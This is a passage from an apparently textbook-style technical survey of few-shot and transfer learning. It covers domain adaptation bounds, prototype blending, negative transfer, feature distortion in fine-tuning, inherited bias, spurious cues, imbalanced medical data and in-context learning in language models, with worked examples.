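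λ cannot be estimated without field labels. Suppose that the museum and field photographs look exactly alike, but the field labels are the reverse of the museum labels. The distance is then zero, yet a rule that is perfect on the museum photographs gets every field photograph wrong. λ is 1, because any rule that gets a photograph right under one labelling gets it wrong under the other, so its source and target errors add up to 1. Without field labels, the biologist could not distinguish this case from one in which the labels agree and λ is zero, since the photographs are the same in both. Measuring λ requires labelled target examples to find the shared rule's target error. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of them to do this accurately would not have needed to adapt a source classifier in the first place.

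Reversed labels are an extreme case, but milder conflicts are common enough, for instance when a museum's labels follow an older classification that treats two species as one. Because labels can conflict, making the two domains look more alike does not guarantee a better result. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that reducing the distance between them can be insufficient when no rule has a low error in both.

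The bound is of little use as a numerical guarantee. Its full version adds a term for estimating d from a limited number of unlabelled examples. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated their theory by classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using linear rules based on 1,600 words and word pairs. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each domain, about what they had, and 95% confidence, the extra term is about 9.7, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews from each domain.

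The distance was still useful for comparing sources. Ben-David and colleagues took clothing reviews as the target and reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods as possible sources. Training on sources with a greater estimated distance from the target led to higher target errors. They judged λ to be negligible because words of praise and complaint mean much the same whatever the product. The biologist would have to make a similar judgement about her labels.

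They also asked how much weight a learner should give to each set when it has a few labelled target examples and many source examples. The bound favours the source examples when target examples are few, and the target examples alone once there are enough. With values chosen to resemble the review data, the changeover came at about 3,130 labelled target reviews. Beyond that point, adding even an unlimited supply of source reviews would have made the bound worse. The changeover for the biologist's task would come at a different number, but with a hundred photographs she is probably far below it and still needs the earlier training.

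### Blending a name with a few photographs

A similar question of weighting comes up when a user has both a text prototype and a few photographs of each class. Unlike the image prototype, the text prototype does not depend on which photographs are in the support set, but it may be in the wrong place. Many methods therefore blend the two:

blended prototype = w × image prototype + (1 − w) × text prototype

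Everything in the network stays fixed, and the only number to choose is w, the weight on the images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, examined the usual statistical argument for choosing it. Let the true class mean be the average of the features over all possible photographs of the class. The expected squared distance from the blended prototype to this mean is

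(1 − w)²g² + w²v

Here g² is the squared distance from the text prototype to the true class mean. The term v is the spread of the class's photographs, meaning their average squared distance from the true mean, divided by K. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that minimises the error:

w = g² / (g² + v)

For a hypothetical class with g² = 0.2 and a spread of 0.8, one photograph gives v = 0.8 and w = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2. The expected squared error of the blend is 0.16, compared with 0.2 for the text prototype alone and 0.8 for the photograph alone. With sixteen photographs, v falls to 0.05 and w rises to 0.8. The blend relies less on the text prototype as photographs accumulate, which seems sensible.

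In practice this weight worked badly. Li and colleagues tested it on ten image collections, using five pre-trained networks and up to sixteen photographs per class. They estimated g² and v from the support set, which requires at least two photographs per class, and compared the formula's weight with the best single weight found by trying every option on the test set. Accuracy was on average 8.5 percentage points lower with the formula's weight than with the best one. The formula's weight on the images averaged 0.96, while the best weight averaged 0.33. The formula did about as badly when the researchers estimated g² and v from many additional photographs, so poor estimates were not the cause.

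Part of the explanation is that the formula minimises the wrong kind of error. In networks like CLIP, text features and image features occupy different regions, so each text prototype is offset from its class's image average by roughly the same amount in the same direction. Li and colleagues found that this shared offset made up 78% of the squared distance between the text prototypes and the image averages. The formula counts this offset as error, so it gives the text prototypes too little weight. But a classifier only compares the scores of different classes. If a photograph scores 0.6 for one species and 0.5 for another, and the offset lowers both by 0.2, the classifier still chooses the first species.

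The offset does not account for most of the lost accuracy, though. When Li and colleagues removed it from the text prototypes in a subset of their tests, they recovered only 26% of the loss. A shared offset has some effect on scores that depend on angles, as theirs did, but the remaining differences between prototypes matter too. They had also predicted that networks with a larger shared offset would lose more accuracy, and found the opposite. They tried to repair the formula by subtracting the offset before computing the weight, but this lowered accuracy by a further 3.9 points. Their proof that the formula has the wrong target is convincing, but they did not find a simple formula to replace it.

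A more direct method is to choose the weight by leave-one-out testing. The program takes one photograph out of the support set, recomputes its class's prototype from the remaining photographs in that class, and checks whether a given weight classifies the photograph correctly. It does this for every photograph and for 101 weights between 0 and 1, and keeps the weight with the most correct answers. The biologist's hundred photographs would give a hundred checks per weight, which is enough to choose the weight reasonably well. In Li and colleagues' tests, the chosen weight scored within 0.9 points of the best one, with no labelled data beyond the support set.

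But the best possible blend was still worse than a good linear probe. The table gives average accuracy in percent for different numbers of photographs per class. LP++ is another linear probe that uses the text prototypes and needs no additional labelled examples.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names alone | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Image prototypes alone | 40.9 | 52.5 | 61.5 | 67.6 | 71.3 |
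| Blend, weight from the formula | – | 54.1 | 62.4 | 68.1 | 71.4 |
| Blend, weight from leave-one-out | – | 68.4 | 70.9 | 73.4 | 75.1 |
| Blend, best weight on the test set | 68.2 | 69.7 | 71.8 | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| CLAP | 69.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 78.5 |
| LP++ | 66.6 | 70.3 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 79.2 |

Over all their tests, CLAP beat the best blend by 1.9 points and LP++ beat it by 1.5, even though the blend's weight was chosen using the test answers, which no real user would have. A blend can move each prototype only along the straight line between the text and image averages, whereas a probe can move it in any direction, including one that separates two easily confused classes. This helped most on textures and similar-looking cars and aircraft, where the probes led by roughly four to seven points with sixteen photographs per class. On food and pets, the names alone already gave almost 90%, so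 the probes had little room to improve.

Names are more useful in some tests than in others. In the top rows of the table, one photograph per class did 24 points worse than the names, whereas in Gu and colleagues' tests of BioCLIP 2 it did better than the names on average. Li and colleagues' collections contain many everyday categories that appear often in the captions used to train CLIP-like networks, and a single photograph is a poor substitute for that training. The name of the biologist's new beetle may not appear in any caption. A text prototype would then be little help in identifying that species, although text prototypes may still help with the other nineteen.

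The choice of pre-trained network may matter more than any of these refinements. Li and colleagues fitted a linear probe, without class names, to the features of DINOv3. This newer network was trained on images alone and is similar in size to one of their CLIP models. With four or more photographs per class, the probe beat the best blend by 7.2 points, while the same probe on CLIP's features scored 2.2 points below that blend. The margins of error are wide, but the direction of the result agrees with FEWTRANS, a few-shot transfer benchmark on which the choice of pre-trained model mattered more than the choice of method.

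## When transfer fails or carries faults into the new task

Earlier training usually helps a system with a new task, but sometimes the system does worse than it would have without that training. This is called negative transfer. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) reviews about fifty methods for preventing it, some of which estimate how similar the old and new domains are.

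Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave the idea an exact form. For a learning algorithm A, negative transfer occurs when

error of A(source data, target data) > error of A(target data alone)

Both errors are error rates on new cases from the target domain. The same algorithm has to produce both, because otherwise a difference between algorithms could cause the gap. For a pre-trained network, this means comparing fine-tuning on the new examples with training the same network on them from random weights.

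With few examples, a pre-trained network should nearly always outperform one trained from scratch. Wang, Dai and colleagues point out that negative transfer becomes more likely when target data are plentiful. A harder test for few-shot learning is whether the adapted model outperforms the same pre-trained model without adaptation. A network that can identify beetles given only their names may get worse after training on five photographs of each, even though its pre-training is still useful.

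### Images unlike those in pre-training

Yu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection*, adapted one pre-trained detector to six very different collections of images. A detector draws a box around each object and names it. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more of the objects, places the boxes more accurately and raises fewer false alarms. Before adaptation, the detector had only the names of the objects.

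| Images | Names alone | 1 example per class | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | 48.8 | 55.6 | 59.4 | 59.6 |
| Fish | 42.0 | 42.7 | 45.5 | 46.3 |
| Underwater organisms | 20.0 | 22.1 | 27.5 | 32.3 |
| Close-ups of insects | 7.3 | 49.1 | 76.8 | 79.2 |
| Aerial views | 5.3 | 24.6 | 35.3 | 41.5 |
| Industrial defects | 1.2 | 15.5 | 25.2 | 28.4 |

A low starting score does not always mean the features are poor. On insects, one example per class raised the score from 7.3 to 49.1, so the detector probably already had useful features but had not linked them to the class names. On industrial defects, ten examples per class raised the score to only 28.4. These scores also reflect how hard each collection is, so they measure distance less directly than the term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

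Adaptation can lower the score where the detector is already good. Domain-RAG, a rival method that used the same detector, pastes the labelled objects onto generated backgrounds to make more training images. With one example per class, it raised the average over the six collections from 20.8 to 33.6. On fish, however, it scored 38.0 with one example and 41.3 with ten, both below the 42.0 that the detector scored from class names alone.

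Yu and colleagues also tested a larger detector on another hundred datasets. Given only class names, it averaged 27.9 on plants and animals and 2.1 on medical images. With ten examples per class, their method raised these averages to 45.9 and 25.8. The medical average rose more, but it was still below the initial average for plants and animals.

Broader pre-training seems to help when the new images differ greatly from the training images. *The Second Challenge on Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection at NTIRE 2026* (Qiu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition on underwater scenes, car parks and damaged cars. One track allowed any pre-training, and the other restricted the source data to COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Averaged over the three domains, the winner of the open track scored 53.8 with one example per class. The winner of the restricted track scored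 28.8 with one example per class and 39.8 with ten.

The teams also used different methods, so pre-training may not explain the whole gap. The winner of the restricted track used an image generator and a vision-language model to make extra training data, so its result depended on more than COCO. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to trace what data the large models in the open track were trained on. That data may have included some of the test classes.

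### Fine-tuning that damages good features

A pre-trained network can have the right features for a task but lose some of their benefit during fine-tuning. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explained how in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

Suppose the correct output for inputs x₁ and x₂ is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The network computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by a final weight v. Pre-training has found b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the network only needs to learn v = 2. The new training data contain a single example, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a correct output of 2.

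A linear probe keeps b₁ and b₂ fixed and sets v to 2, which is right for every input. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2. With very small steps, v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of −1, because each step changes v in proportion to b₁ and b₁ in proportion to v. Training therefore stops at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The example produces no gradient for b₂, so b₂ stays at 1.

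The fine-tuned network gets its training example right, but for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it outputs 1.25 instead of 2. Stopping training earlier would not have helped, since v rose steadily from 0 to 1.25. Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result for networks with two linear layers.

They then tested real networks on ten distribution shifts. In one, the training images were sketches and the test images were photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. In another, the networks trained on images of black bears and sloth bears and were tested on brown bears and polar bears. On new images like the training ones, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and linear probing 82.9%. On the shifted images, probing did better, averaging 66.2% to fine-tuning's 59.3%. Fine-tuning remained better on the two shifts where the test images closely resembled the training images.

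In the example, if training begins with v = 2, the output is already right and nothing needs to change. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe first and then fine-tuned the whole network. This averaged 85.7% accuracy on familiar images and 68.9% on shifted ones, better than either method alone. On the animal images, it changed the features about one-twentieth as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. Early stopping helped much less. Fine-tuning reached only 61.3% on the shifted images even when the researchers used the shifted test data to decide when to stop.

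The smallest training set in these experiments had about 20,000 images, so they were not few-shot. Fewer examples leave more directions like x₂ uncovered, so the problem could be worse for the biologist, but the study did not test this. Yu and colleagues tried a similar two-stage procedure with very few examples. They froze the part of the detector that computes image features, trained the rest, and then trained everything. Across their six collections, this raised the average from 30.8 to 33.3 with one example per class and from 43.1 to 44.6 with five, and made no difference with ten. They trained and tested on the same kind of images, so the gain may come from less overfitting rather than from protection against a shift.

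### Faults inherited from pre-training

Leaving pre-trained features unchanged also preserves their faults. In the invented example, b₂ stayed at 1 because no training example involved x₂. If pre-training had given b₂ a harmful value, that value would have stayed too. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) made this argument for linear classifiers and then looked for such faults in image networks.

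In one experiment, researchers pre-trained a network to distinguish dogs from cats on pictures where people appeared with dogs but never with cats. They then fine-tuned it on 485 pictures of each animal, none with people in them. A person in the picture still strongly affected the network's answers, whether the researchers had retrained only the last layer or every layer. Fine-tuning on pictures without people did not penalize the network for using people as a cue.

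Salman and colleagues also found faults that nobody had planted. Networks trained on ImageNet associate yellow circles with its tennis ball class. The researchers adapted one such network to CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. When they put a yellow circle on the test pictures, the adapted network's answers shifted heavily towards one class. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 did not react this way. Training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures had not removed the association, so the biologist should not expect training on a hundred to remove a similar one.

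Target data that contradict the fault can help, depending on how much of the network is retrained. In another test, Salman and colleagues put a yellow square on some of the dogs in the pre-training data, which made the square a misleading cue. They then added the square to the target pictures evenly across all classes. Full fine-tuning removed the fault, but retraining only the last layer, known as linear probing, did not do so fully. This conflicts with the advice to protect good features, because a linear probe avoids distorting them but is also less able to correct bad ones.

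Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that fine-tuned models can inherit bias, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct it, often with negligible loss of performance. Someone has to know about the bias to make those changes, and they are hard to make with only five photographs per class. To break a link between a beetle and its background, for instance, the biologist would need photographs of each species on several backgrounds.

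Networks also differ in how much bias they keep from pre-training. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) found that the models with the strongest gender biases before fine-tuning also retained them most, while a shallower network mostly took on the biases of the new data. Pre-training can even reduce a bias. In *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025), fine-tuned networks depended slightly less on where things appeared in the picture than networks trained from scratch.

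### Cues that fit by chance

Even with a faultless pre-trained network, a few examples can suggest a wrong rule. *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as a link between a class and a non-essential attribute that holds only in some examples. In a small support set, such links can arise by chance alone.

Suppose the biologist compares two species with five photographs of each. The direction a beetle faces has nothing to do with its species, and each photograph is equally likely to show left or right. The ten photographs then have 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely patterns of left and right. In two of these, direction separates the species perfectly, because all of one species face left and all of the other face right. The probability of a perfect separation by chance is therefore 2/1,024, or 1/512.

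That is small for one attribute, but a picture has many. The probability that at least one of 1,000 independent irrelevant attributes separates the species perfectly is

1 − (511/512)^1000 ≈ 0.86

On average, about two of the thousand attributes will fit. If one further attribute is the real difference between the species, a program that picks at random among all the attributes that fit will pick the real one only about 44% of the time.

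More photographs quickly make these accidents unlikely. With one photograph per class, half of all irrelevant attributes separate the species perfectly. With ten per class, the probability that any of the thousand attributes does so falls to about 0.2%, and with fifty it is about 10⁻²⁷.

Real attributes are not independent, so there are effectively fewer of them. But a linear probe can also combine features, and with hundreds of features it can usually fit even random labels on ten photographs.

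A good prior reduces the danger by ruling out most irrelevant attributes in advance. If pre-training leaves only the real attribute and twenty irrelevant ones, the chance that at least one irrelevant attribute perfectly fits the same ten photographs falls from 86% to about 4%, and the program picks the real attribute about 98% of the time.

A bad prior can be hard to detect. Suppose the network's features mostly describe backgrounds, and the biologist photographed one species on bark and the other on leaves. A background attribute then separates the ten photographs perfectly. Because the network has few attributes, she can correctly conclude that the separation is unlikely to be luck, but wrongly conclude that the classifier has found a difference between the beetles. Holding out one photograph at a time would not reveal the mistake, since every photograph of a species has the same background.

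Collecting more photographs in the same way would not reveal it either. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) studied systematic cues of this kind in sound recordings by mixing sounds such as coughing with backgrounds such as a vacuum cleaner. In matched tests, each class had the same kinds of background in the support and query sets. In mismatched tests, they changed the pairings so that the background no longer indicated the class.

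With a small network and prototypes, accuracy was lower in the mismatched tests than in the matched ones, by 2.3 points with one example per class and by 10.8 points with five. Using five examples instead of one raised accuracy in both kinds of test, but much more in the matched ones. Averaging five recordings reduces their differences and keeps what they share, including a common background.

Large pre-trained networks did better but still lost accuracy. With five examples per class, the accuracy of prototypes built on features from the audio network CLAP (not the linear probe of the same name) fell from 95.3% to 87.0%. The accuracy of Proto-LP, which classifies all the queries together using the similarities between them, fell only from 97.4% to 95.7%. Proto-LP needs a batch of queries, so it would not help someone with a single new recording.

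Abu Ayoub and colleagues suggest that backgrounds mostly change the length of the feature vector, not its direction, so a classifier that ignores length should be safer. Their results give this mixed support. On the CLAP features, a classifier based on cosine similarity, which ignores length, lost 8.7 points, slightly more than ordinary prototypes did. The weakness also occurs with images. *MetaCoCo* (2024), a benchmark of images with misleading contexts, found that most existing few-shot methods were not robust to them.

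A more capable learner may be better at finding the wrong pattern. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a test in which language models read a few worked examples of bets and then judged whether new bets were worth taking. The right answer depended on the expected winnings, but in the examples the researchers chose, every good bet had won and every bad one had lost. Smaller models answered more or less at random, while larger ones could follow the misleading pattern and began to get the answers consistently wrong.

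### Medical images in realistic proportions

Most few-shot experiments supply the same number of examples for every class. Hospitals rarely can, because some diseases and disease stages are much less common than others. Researchers also often use a validation set of labelled examples to choose hyperparameters, which can double the number of labels needed. In *Few-Shot, Now for Real*, Silva-Rodríguez, Shakeri and colleagues (2025) tested few-shot learning without balanced classes or a validation set.

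The researchers used three pre-trained medical models, one each for tissue slides, eye images and chest X-rays, on nine datasets. All the models could classify images from the names of the conditions alone. To adapt the models, the researchers drew support sets in three ways, always with the same total number of examples. Balanced sets had the same number of examples for each class. Realistic sets followed the natural class frequencies, so a rare class could be missing. Intermediate sets had at least one example of each class.

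A small random support set can easily miss a rare class. Suppose a task has five classes and a support set of twenty random examples, an average of four per class. A condition that makes up 2% of cases has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of being absent from that set.

The table gives the results for an average of four examples per class, over twenty random draws. Each score is the mean of the accuracies for the individual classes, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. TIP-Adapter stores the labelled images and combines a new image's similarity to them with the scores from the class names.

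| Method | Balanced | At least one of each | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names alone, no adaptation | 50.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| TIP-Adapter | 60.8 | 37.4 | 37.7 |
| TIP-Adapter, fine-tuned | 63.1 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| Linear probe started from names | 59.0 | 55.3 | 54.4 |
| CLAP (the linear probe) | 57.8 | 56.2 | 55.5 |
| LP++ | 58.0 | 56.1 | 53.9 |
| SS-Text+ | 63.0 | 61.1 | 60.2 |

With balanced examples, every method comfortably beat the unadapted models. With realistic, imbalanced examples, TIP-Adapter scored 12 points below the unadapted models. TIP-Adapter adds up the similarities to all the stored images of a class, so a common disease gets a higher total because it has more images. Missing classes were not the main reason, since TIP-Adapter did just as badly when every class had at least one example.

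The linear probes lost less on average, but on eye images some of them also did worse than the unadapted model, which used only the class names. That model scored 56.8, compared with 54.9 for LP++ and 54.4 for the plain probe. Three of the nine datasets already have classes of roughly equal size, so the averages may understate the harm where some diseases are much more common than others.

The harm in these cases came from adapting to a lopsided sample. It was not negative transfer as Wang, Dai and colleagues define it, because the unadapted models had the same pre-training.

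Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues proposed SS-Text+ as a remedy. It starts from each class's text prototype and adds the average of the class's labelled images, weighted more heavily when there are more of them. In a support set of twenty, the formula multiplies the average image by 0.8 for a class with four examples and by 0.05 for a class with one. For a class with no examples, the prototype comes only from the class name. A final step pushes the prototypes apart, which added 0.7 points in a test with an average of sixteen examples per class. The method computes the prototypes directly, without gradient steps, so it requires no choice of learning rate or stopping time.

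Another remedy is to give errors on rare classes more weight in training. With an average of sixteen examples per class and at least one in every class, this raised the plain linear probe's score from 61.9 to 64.0. Weighting cannot help a class that has no examples, because there are no errors to weight.

Every method in the table used fixed settings and no validation set, so the drop from balanced to realistic sets comes from the imbalance alone. Tuning might have improved some of the rival methods. But when the researchers gave a plain linear probe extra labelled examples, training on them improved accuracy more than using them to choose the settings.

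## Learning from examples in the prompt

In 2020 OpenAI showed that its language model GPT-3 could do many tasks without any change to its weights. The user put a few solved examples of a task in the prompt, the text the model receives as input, and added an unsolved case at the end. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* describes prompts that contained several translations, word corrections or sums, followed by one for the model to complete. Tom Brown and colleagues, who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, called this in-context learning. As *Nested Learning* (2025) restates their definition, the model uses knowledge from pre-training to infer a new task from its context alone, whether the context contains examples or a description.

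The biologist could try this with written field notes. She types ten descriptions of beetles, each followed by the name of the species, and then an eleventh description with no name. The model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of features for each token. GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network whose layers revise these features by a calculation called attention. At each position, attention adds up information from the earlier positions:

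output = Σ aᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is a vector that the layer computes from token i, and the weight aᵢ grows with how well token i matches the current position. A softmax makes the weights sum to one, as in Matching Networks. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the most probable continuation is its answer.

Learning from examples in the prompt does not change the model's weights. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) says that in-context learning adapts the model's behaviour through activations, the temporary numbers that a network computes from its input, while fine-tuning adapts it through the weights. The biologist's ten examples therefore stop affecting the model if she deletes them from the prompt.

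### Recognising a task from pre-training

One explanation is that the model has already learned the task and uses the examples only to identify it. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) summarises a theory of this kind by Xie and colleagues (2022) that treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. Pre-training gives each possible task a prior probability, and each example raises the probability of the tasks that fit it.

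*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) uses a list of countries and cities to illustrate the problem. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit two rules equally well, because each city is both its country's capital and its largest city. "Australia → Sydney" favours the largest-city rule, since the capital is Canberra.

Suppose that the capital rule is the familiar one, with prior odds of 99 to 1 over the largest-city rule. Suppose also that lists of largest cities give the right city 90% of the time, while lists of capitals wrongly give the largest city 18% of the time. An example like Sydney is then five times as probable under the largest-city rule, and each such example divides the odds by five:

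odds for the familiar rule after n examples = 99 / 5ⁿ

The odds against the new rule fall from 99 to 1 to 19.8 to 1 after one example and to about 4 to 1 after two. The third example makes the new rule more likely than not, with odds of 125 to 99 in its favour, or a probability of about 56%. After five examples the probability is 97%. If the odds had started at a million to one against the new rule, it would have become more likely than not at the ninth example. A rule with a prior probability of exactly zero stays at zero however many examples support it.

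Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* that a model can efficiently pick up tasks from examples in its prompt if its pre-training data are a mixture of such tasks. They concluded that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than about learning it.

Tong and colleagues tested how much the choice of examples matters by asking language models to name the sport associated with a country. In one set of prompts, the examples used distinctive national or traditional sports, which made the intended rule clear. In the other, several rules could explain the examples. Given eight examples, Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025, answered 60.2% of the test questions correctly when the examples were clear and 20.2% when they were ambiguous.

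### Learning a mapping that is new

If a model only has to recognise the task, wrong labels should do little harm. A prompt of film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" still looks like a sentiment task when the labels are random. Pan and colleagues used this to separate recognising a task from learning it. They tested GPT-3 and two families of open models, LLaMA and OPT, on 16 classification datasets under three conditions. The first used the correct labels. The second used labels drawn at random from the same set, so that only recognition could help. The third removed the task description and replaced the labels with meaningless numbers, letters or symbols, so the model had to learn from the examples which label went with which inputs.

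Given eight randomly labelled examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, scored about 10 points above guessing. Larger models and more examples barely improved on this. With meaningless labels, small models gained little from extra examples, but large ones improved steadily. With sixteen such examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well as with the real labels. The improvement was smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

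It is less clear that the large models were learning something new. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, argue that a model can handle meaningless labels by finding the most similar example in the prompt and copying its label. When reviews have labels such as "7", the model still judges their similarity by sentiment, which it knows from pre-training. To remove that help, they gave Llama-3-8B ten classes defined by a random linear function of the model's internal word vectors. Its accuracy stayed near 10%, no better than guessing. It did much better when the same items recurred in the prompt and it only had to copy their labels. A small network trained on the random functions could learn them, so the task was possible.

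Wang and colleagues also trained small transformers on linear functions, then gave them examples of quadratic ones. With enough examples, the transformers' errors approached those of a linear model fitted to the same points. The transformers were adapting to the examples, but only by fitting the kind of function they were trained on.

Recognition in a strict sense does not fully explain learning from examples in the prompt either. In *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), every model with more than 400 million weights was almost perfect at continuing patterns of randomly chosen tokens, which it could hardly have memorised. But performance still depended on the structure of the task and how common the tokens were, so the models were not running a general procedure that works on any symbols. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning may be an advanced form of recognition. Their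 experiment measures whether a model can use a new labelling, but not how it does so.

### An implicit update to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe the effect of a prompt as if it were a change to the weights. Within a layer, attention produces a vector for the new case, and a matrix W then multiplies that vector. Let the vector be a when the prompt has no examples and a + δ when it has some. The layer gives the same result without the examples if one adds this correction to W:

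ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / (a·a)

Multiplying the correction by a gives Wδ, exactly what the examples contributed. For example, if W = (2, 1), a = (1, 2) and δ = (2, −1), the layer outputs 4 without the examples and 7 with them. The correction is 3 × (1, 2) / 5 = (0.6, 1.2), so the changed weights are (2.6, 2.2). These weights also give 7 when applied to a.

This correction has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA adapter. But the computer never calculates or stores it, and it changes with the query because *a* does. Fine-tuning produces one set of weights that is used for all queries.

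The equation also holds for a nonsense prompt and for a network with random weights, so it doesn't explain why the examples improve the answers. Dherin and colleagues get closer to an explanation with a simplified model whose attention has no softmax and whose weights are chosen by hand. In this model, the examples have the same effect as one step of gradient descent on the squared error. Suppose the model predicts y = ωx, starts from ω = 0, and sees the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). A step of size 0.1 moves ω to 1, and a step of size 0.2 moves it to 2, which fits both points. A transformer's weights can therefore carry out a learning rule, but this doesn't show that ordinary pre-training produces such weights.

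### How varied the training tasks have to be

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured how far transformers can generalize beyond their training tasks. In each task, the output was a weighted sum of ten inputs. The ten weights formed a vector of length one, so each task corresponds to a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The researchers trained twelve small transformers on tasks from caps of the sphere, which extended between 15° and 180° from their centre, and tested them on tasks from the whole sphere. Each prompt had up to 50 examples.

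Transformers trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and badly outside it. Those trained on wider caps did about equally well on the whole sphere. Adding noise to the examples raised this threshold to about 135°.

The untrained region is smaller than the angle suggests. In ten dimensions, a cap that reaches 120° covers about 94% of the sphere, and one that reaches 135° covers about 99%. Still, the tasks left out at 120° lie up to 60° from the nearest training task, so the transformers were extrapolating. An exact Bayesian predictor could not have done this, because it assigns every task outside the cap a prior of zero and can at best converge to the nearest task inside. The Bayesian account therefore describes these transformers only approximately.

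Inside their caps, the specialised transformers predicted better from short prompts than least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear function. In exchange, they lost the ability to handle other tasks. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds a similar trade-off. When pre-training includes more unusual tasks, a model handles a shift in distribution better but can do worse when data are scarce.

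Training on more varied tasks does not help with every kind of new task. In Goddard and colleagues' main experiments, all the tasks were linear, both inside and outside the cap. When Wang and colleagues tested transformers on quadratic functions, training on a wider variety of linear tasks did not improve the results.

### Tests on formal tasks

Nobody can list all the tasks in a commercial model's pre-training data. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, De Wynter (2025) reduced this problem by using strings of arbitrary symbols generated by simple automata. He tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks with up to 100 examples, and collected about 1.89 million predictions per model. Eight of the tasks were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a string contained a certain pattern or whether a list of moves led out of a maze. He deliberately mislabelled 5% of the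 items, so a model that had learned the true rule could score only about 95%.

For seven of the nine tasks, the best average accuracy came with 50 or 100 examples. The best average was 94% for finding a pattern, 80% for deciding whether a binary string had an even number of zeros, and 63% for checking a route through a maze. On the ninth task, which asked for the final balance of a vending machine, it was 16%.

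Some of the improvement came from learning the format of the answer. With two examples and no description, average accuracy on the yes-or-no tasks was often about 20%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because answers in the wrong format counted as errors. The later examples must also have taught the rule, since an accuracy of 94% is far above chance.

De Wynter also trained ordinary classifiers, such as nearest neighbours and small neural networks, on five of the tasks. The best classifier beat the language models' best average on three of them. This comparison favours the classifiers, because they had 2,000 training examples while the language models had at most 100 in a prompt.

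The models relied heavily on the kind of data shown in the prompt. Accuracy tended to fall as the test strings grew less like the examples, most of all with chain-of-thought prompts, which show or ask for intermediate steps. Replacing the task description with random words did little harm once there were many examples. De Wynter concluded that in-context learning meets a formal definition of learning but is not a robust form of it. He tested models from 2023 and 2024 but left out reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. He expected those to do better but to show some of the same weaknesses.

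### Instructions that conflict with the examples

A user's wording may also be unfamiliar to the model. Tong and colleagues mention speakers of Indian English who write "revert" to mean "reply", although in programming text the word usually means "undo". They call an instruction unsupported if pre-training never paired it with the intended task. They use theory to examine whether examples in the prompt can make up for an unsupported instruction.

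The earlier odds of 99 to 1 show why the answer depends on how often the wording changes. Suppose one misleading instruction at the top of the prompt multiplies the odds for the familiar rule by 25, to 2,475 to 1. It then takes five examples instead of three to make the familiar rule the less likely one. If every example instead has its own misleading instruction, which doubles the odds for the familiar rule, each example reduces them by a factor of only 2.5, and it takes six. If each instruction multiplies the odds by five, it cancels its example completely, and no number of examples is enough.

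Tong and colleagues tested the difference with Qwen3-235B on three-digit addition, using examples that gave correct sums but replaced the plus sign. When every example used a multiplication sign, the model's confidence in the correct digits changed a lot with each added example at first, then settled. When the sign varied between multiplication, division and subtraction, the confidence still fluctuated after many examples. They used one fixed question, so the result illustrates the theory more than it confirms it. Their proof for a repeated unsupported instruction also assumes a particular way of extending the Bayesian calculation to instructions with zero probability, which a real model need not follow.

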